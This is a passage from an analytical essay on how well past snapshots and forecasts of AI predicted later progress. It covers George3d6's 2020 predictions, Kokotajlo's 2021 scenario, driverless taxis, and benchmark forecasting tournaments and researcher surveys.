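The wider record of forecasts has similar problems. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, examined a collection of forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some of the most famous predictions may also be misquoted. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.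 Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers said the reporter had invented quotations. Muehlhauser also guessed, but wasn't confident, that the best sceptics of the 1960s would have seemed convincing at the time. It is just as hard to know now whether AlexNet would have looked likely in 2010.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Histories of the decade feature images, speech and Go because AI did so well at them. Hanson tried to avoid this bias by asking experts about their fields as people had defined them 20 years earlier, since anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded. A list of tasks chosen in 2010, without knowing the outcome, would also have included tidying a kitchen, folding laundry and looking after an elderly person at home. No robot could do these reliably in 2010 or in 2020, so for these tasks the state of AI in 2010 was a good forecast of its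 state ten years later.

The state of AI in 2010 was a poor guide to 2020 because it gave no way to tell which failures would last. In 2010 programs couldn't beat Go professionals, predict the shapes of unfamiliar proteins, or tidy kitchens. By 2020 they could do the first two but not the third. A forecaster would have been wrong to assume either that every failure would last or that none would. A failure in 2010 was therefore almost no evidence about whether AI would still fail at the same task in 2020 (its likelihood ratio was close to 1).

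AI's successes in 2010 were much better evidence about 2020 than its failures, so the claim about 2010 holds only for what AI could not yet do. Programs that could read handwritten digits or beat people at chess in 2010 could still do so in 2020. Boi Faltings, one of Hanson's experts, said in 2013 that programs for constraint problems, such as fitting a timetable together, had passed human ability 20 years earlier and had since moved further ahead.

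### What the research papers revealed

The 2006 paper that George3d6 cited in the forum thread had already combined AlexNet's two main techniques, convolutional networks and training on graphics chips. AlexNet's other techniques were mostly refinements, and the Toronto team cited earlier work for several of them. On this view, the ideas behind the coming decade's AI had already been published by 2010.

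But many other methods were in print too, and neural networks had a worse record than most. Researchers had been excited about them in the 1980s, when several groups found an efficient way to train networks with more than one layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton admit in the 2017 edition of their paper that the method "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates". Many researchers concluded that training a deep network from random starting weights was too hard. The leading computer vision conference later rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought could give no insight into how to design a vision system.

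We can use rough, invented numbers to estimate how much the 2006 paper should have changed an observer's forecast. Suppose someone in 2010 gave neural networks a 5% chance of dominating AI by 2020. If they were going to dominate, there was perhaps a 90% chance that someone would already have published a working version of the main ingredients. If they weren't, the chance might be 30%, since researchers publish promising results for many methods that never succeed. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 14%. That is a much bigger change than a list of failures would justify, but the observer should still have expected neural networks not to dominate.

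A few people did bet on neural networks, and they had evidence beyond the 2006 paper. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech using CUDA, Nvidia's software for running other calculations on its graphics chips. The results were so good that they surprised Hinton, who told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and then asked the company for a free one, which it refused. LeCun had the cheque reader, which showed that convolutional networks could do commercial work. Hinton had also seen networks become easy to use by about 1993, as computers got faster. In the *Geoffrey Hinton interview* published by DeepLearning.AI, he recalls using a computer in 1986 that performed less than 100,000 operations a second, whereas by about 1993 people had machines that managed around 10 million.

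This evidence was good, and anyone in the field could have examined it. But Hinton and others had believed in neural networks since the 1980s on broadly similar grounds: the method worked on small problems, the brain seemed to do something similar, and computers kept getting faster. For two decades, forecasts based on this belief were poor. Someone who predicted in 1990 on these grounds that neural networks would dominate AI by 2000 would have been wrong. The believers had picked the right method, but they couldn't tell from those grounds when it would succeed.

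They were also unsure which version of it would work. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out unsupervised pre-training, a first round of training without labels, to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help. Labelled training alone was enough for years of further progress in image recognition. Training without labels became central later in the decade, mainly in language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where it took a different form.

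In 2010, nobody had yet combined neural networks, ImageNet and CUDA, as AlexNet would in 2012. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, was hardly thinking about neural networks. A mentor had told her in 2007 that her idea for ImageNet went too far, and the 2009 paper on it got only a poster at its conference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, intended CUDA more for scientists' simulations than for AI. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. After the winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest barely improved on the previous year's result, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet had been a mistake. Since even Li had doubts a year before AlexNet, an outside observer in 2010 could hardly have been confident in ImageNet.

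George3d6 was therefore partly right. Someone who read widely in 2010 could have put neural networks on a short list of methods that might matter, though the abilities of existing systems alone would not have justified including them. That reader would not have learned from the same papers that the breakthrough would come in 2012, or that the methods would spread from photographs to Go, translation and proteins by the end of the decade.

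### What the price of computing revealed

Faster and cheaper hardware was the easiest part of the decade to foresee. Frey and Osborne cite estimates by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a calculation fell by an average of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by 64% a year in the 1980s and 1990s. Over a decade, a calculation becomes about 100 times cheaper at the slower rate and about 27,000 times cheaper at the faster one. An observer in 2010 would have had trouble choosing between those rates, but either implied that researchers in 2020 could afford far more computing.

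Some people based forecasts of AI on the growth of computing power. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had for years expected human-level AI in about the mid-2020s, largely for this reason, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had used similar reasoning to arrive at 2029. Cheaper computing is a reason to expect progress of some kind, but not to expect it from neural networks rather than support vector machines, because both run faster on better chips. To predict abilities from hardware, a forecaster also needed to know how much a given method improves with more computing power.

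AlexNet supplied some of that knowledge. Its makers found that their results improved as they made the network larger and trained it for longer. They wrote in 2012 that they could improve the results further "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". By 2015, researchers had cut the error rate by another factor of three or more, using better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. The forecast was sound and rested on a measured relationship between a network's size and its performance. In 2010 nobody had measured that relationship on anything as large as ImageNet.

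Even a perfect forecast of computing prices would have greatly underestimated how much computing AI researchers would use. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took several hundred thousand times as many operations as training AlexNet had eight years earlier. Most of that increase came from companies using many more chips and running them for longer, because AlexNet and its successors had worked. Within months of the 2012 contest, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Forecasters in 2010 had no trend in that kind of spending to extend.

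## Whether 2020 stands to 2030 as 2010 stood to 2020

The commenter assumed that 2020 would be about as poor a guide to 2030 as 2010 had been to 2020. That generalises from a single decade, but people have built AI systems since the 1950s, so there are several other decades to compare.

### Earlier decades

In the early years, people who looked at what AI could do expected far too much of it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey in which 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence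 within 20 years.

Some famous predictions were more careful than they sound. Simon's often-quoted claim from 1960 was that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

The optimists did have evidence. By the late 1950s programs could prove theorems in logic and play a fair game of draughts. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English, but its vocabulary was only 250 words, it used six rules of grammar, and the organisers had picked sentences it could handle. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was expected soon. The government then cancelled its funding for machine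 translation.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argued that AI researchers are optimistic partly because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field. It estimated that this makes their typical forecast of human-level AI about two decades too early.

One historian quoted by Muehlhauser thought the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the start. Someone who assumed in 1970 that AI would still fail at the same tasks in 1980 would have been right about most of them. In the 1980s, companies bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules written down from interviews with specialists. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year. But the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases, and many companies had lost interest by the early 1990s.

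So a snapshot of AI was too encouraging in 1960, fairly accurate in 1970, too encouraging again in the mid-1980s, and too discouraging in 2010. Each time, observers didn't know whether the current methods would keep working on harder problems. The translation program of 1954 and LeCun's cheque reader were both small successes on restricted tasks, but only the cheque reader's method went on to do much more. The commenter's parallel therefore depends on whether the methods of 2020 still had much room to improve, and can't be a general law about decades.

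### What an observer in 2020 knew

In one respect an observer in 2020 was much better placed than one in 2010. The best image recognition systems of 2010 used a method that had nearly disappeared from the ImageNet contest by 2014. GPT-2 was a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that the leading language models of 2026 still build on. A transformer processes text by letting each word draw information from the words before it, and training determines which ones matter. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers also published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, and nobody had anything similar for large neural networks in 2010.

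Other developments made 2020 a worse guide. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model with a further stage of training for reasoning. In this stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Companies also began to sell agents, models connected to software that lets them take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. A programming agent can edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

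AI companies have since started using such agents in their own research. If the agents speed up that research, progress in the late 2020s will depend partly on abilities that no system had in 2020. Nothing comparable happened in the 2010s; researchers did not use AlexNet, for example, to design its successors.

### George3d6's list

George3d6 answered the commenter in 2020 by listing what neural networks would probably do by 2030. The list has six items, though George3d6 counted five. George3d6 considered most of them practically certain and only the one about regulated work debatable, because that one depended on regulators and public acceptance.

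**Games.** George3d6's first prediction was that AI would play any possible game better than people if a team worked on that game and the program had roughly human limits on what it could see and do. A reader objected that some conceivable games amount to holding a convincing conversation. George3d6 then narrowed the claim to more or less any popular competitive game, such as those with cash prizes above $1,000. This claim is hard to disprove, because a game that no team has tried doesn't count against it.

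George3d6 had added that AI might manage this even without a team working on the particular game, and general-purpose models have made some progress toward that. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions about the year, included one that AI would still be unable to play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old. That prediction had apparently proved wrong by August. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is probably close to what a child would need. But Pokémon waits for the player to move, so finishing it is weak evidence of how well a model would play fast games against skilled opponents.

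**3D images and short video.** George3d6 expected that by 2030 AI would do with 3D images and videos of under five minutes everything it could do with flat images in 2020, such as labeling and outlining the objects in a photograph and generating convincing faces of people who didn't exist. This prediction had come true by 2025, when Google's Veo 3 could generate short clips with matching sound from a written description, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could generate a scene that a user could move around in for a few minutes.

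**Articles from searched sources.** This prediction has also come true. George3d6's example was asking for an article about Peru's economic climate in 2028 without supplying any documents. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with references. Such reports contain mistakes, but George3d6 didn't predict that they would be error-free.

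**Translation.** The prediction was human-level translation between almost any two languages, good enough for a biology paper but not for texts that need a lot of interpretation, such as a paper in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. For widely written languages, the prediction of human-level translation looks about right. Covering almost any language is much harder, since there are roughly 7,000 and most have little written text to learn from. The exception for difficult texts now looks too cautious, because language models can explain an ambiguous term and compare ways of translating it. A proper test would need expert translators to judge whole papers.

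George3d6 predicted that networks would learn to control machines such as robot arms by reinforcement, trying actions and getting a score for the results. Laboratories were already doing this, and in 2019 OpenAI had used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The prediction is true, but it included no specific task for robots to achieve, such as tidying a kitchen, so we learn little from it about how far robots have come.

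**Regulated work.** The last prediction was that people would use AI in fields such as accounting, insurance and medical diagnosis, where it already outperformed them but rules and institutions kept it out. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, mostly for reading scans. Most of them assist a doctor who still makes the decision, so the prediction has only partly come true so far.

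George3d6 did well on this list. Three of the six items have clearly come true, and the other three have partly come true or can be counted as true depending on how strictly one reads them. But each item takes something that neural networks could do in 2020, or nearly do, and extends it to more cases. As in 2010, existing successes were a good guide to what would still work later.

### What the list left out

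George3d6 also bet that, apart from audio processing, little beyond the list would cause much excitement by 2030. That prediction failed quickly. GPT-3 appeared within weeks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, open-ended conversation, which was not on the list, became one of the most common uses of AI. Programming agents followed, and programming was not on the list either.

In 2020, GPT-3 could add small numbers but got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved a problem about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system proved that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers, within a finite time. According to The Straits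 Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the work took 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours.

On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger result on the same problem. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a bigger announcement overshadowed it that day. Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

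Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they confirmed that the code compiles and that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof.

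The two results came about in different ways. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports from Quanta Magazine's coverage that the Riemann proof took months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of which its system had produced from a single prompt. People don't yet understand the Riemann argument, and Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

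George3d6 allowed that combinations of the listed abilities might build up to something bigger. That exception could cover a mathematical agent, which combines writing, searching and learning by trial and error, all of which appear on the list in some form. But if the exception is read that broadly, the wager rules out almost no future system. A reader in 2020 would have taken the wager to mean that AI would not be writing software or proving famous conjectures.

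### A forecast from 2021

Sixteen months after George3d6's list, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, did much better at predicting what would cause excitement. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecasts AI's development year by year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then treated it as if it had happened and wrote an account of 2023, and continued in the same way.

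In the story, companies turn text predictors into chatbots in 2022, and by 2023 they earn enough from them to recover the cost of training within about a year. By 2025, making models bigger is no longer the exciting part, and developers work on running them for longer before they answer. They do this with what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies, in which several copies of a model divide up a task and pass notes to each other. In 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned".

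These parts of the essay hold up well. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the essay with Kokotajlo and notes that OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. Reasoning models and agents closely match the 2025 section. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and now thinks the number is in the billions.

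He did worse on politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024, and by 2026 an internet split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He thought American conservatives would have their own email, social network and payment system, running on their own inferior AI. In the interview he said he had basically missed on propaganda, although he was unsure how much goes on unseen, since people who run bot farms don't publish their results. The split did not happen. Some people left Twitter for rival networks after Elon Musk bought it, but plenty of users on the left stayed.

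Kokotajlo also expected enough new chip factories by 2024 to ease the shortage of AI chips, but the shortage got worse. *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a review on LessWrong, counted seven factories that had opened from 2022 to 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

The same review scored 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, nine ambiguous or partly right and seven wrong. The fully right share fell from seven of nine in 2022 to seven of 16 in 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The reviewer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much.

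Kokotajlo sometimes predicted the right outcome but the wrong route to it. As with the commenter's self-driving cars, the outcome was more likely than any one route. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected AI to reach expert level at it in 2025, and developers to then use the same technology for assistants. Meta built a strong Diplomacy program, Cicero, in 2022, but it had little to do with later agents, which developers trained on mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have thought more about the business side, because processing video games is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

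When Collier asked about his method, Kokotajlo said he had worked through the implications of existing technology and kept asking what the obvious next step was. A program that predicts text well can be turned into one that holds a conversation, then one that writes notes to itself on the way to an answer, and then several copies can check each other's work. He combined this with trends in spending and model size, and says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. His success is not evidence that a snapshot of AI was enough to forecast from, because he also used his idea of how the technology worked and how fast its inputs were growing.

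Kokotajlo also had an advantage over George3d6, who wrote just before GPT-3 came out. By August 2021 Kokotajlo had been able to study GPT-3 for over a year, and his story covers only the five years after that. It is also one essay among many, and people return to it because it predicted well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. Alexander was introducing a new scenario that the two had worked on together, so he had some reason to be generous.

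The most dramatic part of Kokotajlo's forecast is still untested. He stopped at 2026 because he found the next part hard to write. In a later note he said he had expected AI to take over in 2027, followed by explosive technological change by about 2029. Asked how far his record should make people trust his newer predictions, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". His next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and at first erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which he founded, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

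### Autonomous cars

The commenter's example was a prediction that autonomous cars would be commercially available in 2030, which becomes less likely if it specifies that Uber will provide them. Months later, in December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up. The deal left Uber almost no chance of succeeding itself, but it barely affected the broader prediction.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was already further ahead. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix. Over the next few years, though, the technology seemed to stall. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance described self-driving cars as stuck in "perpetual beta" 13 years after Google began its project, while AI for language and images advanced quickly. Vance thought this was because researchers usually score AI on its average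 performance, but a car also has to be safe in rare, difficult cases. In Kokotajlo's account of 2023, self-driving cars are not arriving any time soon. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in late 2024.

Waymo's service had grown to cover 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In some of the newest cities, Waymo at first admitted riders gradually from a waiting list, but since October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to download the app and hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Using regulators' data, Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) counted about 1.5 million driverless rides in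 California in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier.

The same data show that the service still depends on people and has grown unevenly. Waymo's staff helped a car remotely about four times for every 100 rides in the third quarter. The company took its cars off freeways for more than two months before the end of July, and weekly rides in September were only about 8% above their April peak. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo reported six collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data, though this includes even the lightest contact.

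If "commercially available" means an ordinary person can pay for a driverless ride, the prediction came true well before 2030. If it means a car that someone can buy and leave to drive itself on any road, Waymo's service doesn't qualify, because its cars drive only in areas the company has prepared and regulators have approved.

Someone who looked at Waymo's trials near Phoenix in early 2020 and expected the same in more places would have been right. By late 2023, an observer with three more years of evidence could easily have been more pessimistic because one competitor had failed.

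### With four years left

Part of the commenter's parallel can be judged before 2030. A prediction that something will happen by then can come true early, as George3d6's did for video, and a prediction that something won't happen can fail early, though it can't come true until the decade is over. In 2020 no AI system could write a substantial piece of software, multiply reliably from a written question, or prove a famous conjecture. AI systems have since done all three. For tasks AI couldn't yet do, 2020 was therefore a poor guide to 2030, just as 2010 had been to 2020.

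The parallel is weaker for methods. Someone who bet in 2020 on larger transformers would have done far better than someone who bet in 2010 on that year's best image recognition method. Kokotajlo's essay suggests that knowing about transformers helped a good deal in predicting the next five years, at least for someone who thought hard about how people would use them.

The compute and money going into methods that kept improving also grew very fast in both decades, unlike in the 1970s. The two decades support the idea that today's failures are a poor guide to what AI will fail at later, while such growth continues. They are much weaker evidence about what happens if it stops, and two decades are still very few cases.

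The 2010s also show how much can change in a decade's last four years. By the end of 2016, AlexNet had transformed image recognition and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Anyone reviewing the decade then could have seen that 2010 had been a poor guide to it, but the transformer, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had not yet appeared. The last four years of the 2020s could bring as many surprises, or far fewer if current methods reach a limit.

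## How far ahead numerical forecasts of AI have been accurate

George3d6 and Kokotajlo made their forecasts in words, so their accuracy depends partly on how generously one reads them. Other researchers have asked large groups of people for numbers, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year, or the year by which AI will have an even chance of being able to do some task. Enough of these forecasts can now be scored to compare one-year forecasts with forecasts for several decades ahead.

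### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, helped score the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group expected much faster progress than most AI researchers did.

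The table gives the group's median forecasts, meaning that half the respondents gave a higher number and half a lower one.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
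| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) mentions that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, so people who answered late had already seen more than half of the eventual rise.

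Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and found two likely causes. Some respondents noted that the tasks were hard but didn't check how fast scores were rising. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times in a year. Even triple the correct starting figure would have been only $19.2 billion.

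Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for the next year as those who expected them later. The accuracy of someone's one-year forecast was therefore little help in judging their forecast for the next decade.

### One to four years ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025.

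The most difficult benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics contests. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they thought 50% was possible so soon. On the day of the first deadline, ten months after the forecasts, Google published a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%, about the level the forecasters had expected after almost four years.

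Forecasters had assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and 50.3% was far out in the tail. This was partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be higher than 50.3% even by 2026.

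The forecasters would have missed by much less in 2022 if Google had published Minerva a day later. Their forecasts were also closer on other benchmarks. They expected a score of 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the actual score was about 68%. Progress was slightly faster than expected on a test of understanding videos, and slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the program.

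Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year, published in July 2022, were good. By June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was only a little above the middle. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had just seen how badly the first forecasts had failed, and he worked out which specific improvements were likely and how much each would add. Most of those improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The original MATH forecast for 2025 was much too low, since OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 95% in September 2024.

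Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. They included experts on AI, pandemics, climate or nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have top records in scored forecasting tournaments. The institute's report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

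AI surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

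Across all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

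The institute also compared people's accuracy with their views on whether AI or another threat would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and found no correlation. Like the AI Digest survey, this suggests that a good record over a few years doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

In 2025 the institute started a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, found that the great majority of their forecasts were far below what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared some of these forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score was already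 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

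AI Digest's respondents forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The LEAP panel answered more than half a year later and had more evidence, but forecast lower scores for a date a year further off. AI Digest's respondents were relatively junior and unusually convinced that progress would be fast, and they were right on this question. The choice of forecasters can therefore matter more than how far ahead they are looking.

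### Decades ahead

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, about 740 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and over 1,000 in December 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% took part.

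The survey asks when various tasks will become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Each respondent answers questions about four tasks. Some respondents are given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the year for each, while others are given years and estimate the probabilities. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves.

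The median respondent to a 2016 survey expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. AI did so about 26 years early, in November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest. The best human score was 90.

The 2016 respondents gave 2066 as the date for AI to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. This forecast is harder to score, because the question requires AI to do so "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with the theorems. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. That result and the hundreds that OpenAI released in October show that AI can produce proofs of the required standard.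 The Erdős result doesn't meet the condition about inventing theorems, because Erdős chose the conjecture, but 2066 now looks decades too late.

The 2023 survey added a question about when AI, given a list of famous unsolved problems "such as the Millennium Prize problems", will be able to solve one "without more input from humans". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The survey's combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year, and Todd reports that the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later. The survey counts a task as feasible up to a year before anyone completes it, so the right answer was arguably even earlier.

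These errors are very large, but the long-range forecasts that can be scored so far are a biased sample. A 2016 forecast that something will happen in 2051 can be proved too late at any time before then, as the Putnam forecast was, but it can't be proved too early until 2051. Every known miss among forecasts whose dates haven't arrived must therefore be a forecast that was too late. The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s have had time to fail in both directions, and many of the famous ones were much too early.

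Forecasts from a 2016 survey for the following few years looked very good at first. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey's 32 tasks in 2023 and found that six had happened earlier than the median respondent expected and six were late. The respondents had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander judged that it did. They were badly wrong about only one task, beating people at the video game Angry Birds.

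The 2022 survey suggests that this was partly luck. Respondents expected five tasks to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT did all five about three months later, in the judgment of Alexander's three graders. Respondents also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had already played that well in 2019. The tasks they expected first were hardly more likely to be achieved first.

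Alexander noticed that respondents in both surveys put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. He compared this to Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. If people choose a number of years because it sounds reasonable for a hard problem, they will give about the same number whenever someone asks. The medium tasks were in fact five to ten years away in 2016, so those forecasts looked accurate. By 2022, AI could already do several of them. The typical forecast date was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have been six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and unchanged if they had kept to the same dates.

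The longest-range answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the survey asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another group the same about every *occupation*, after questions about specific jobs such as surgeon and lorry driver, and the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. On the task question, people asked for years answered 17 years on average, while the answers of people asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to the answers and combining them also require judgment calls.

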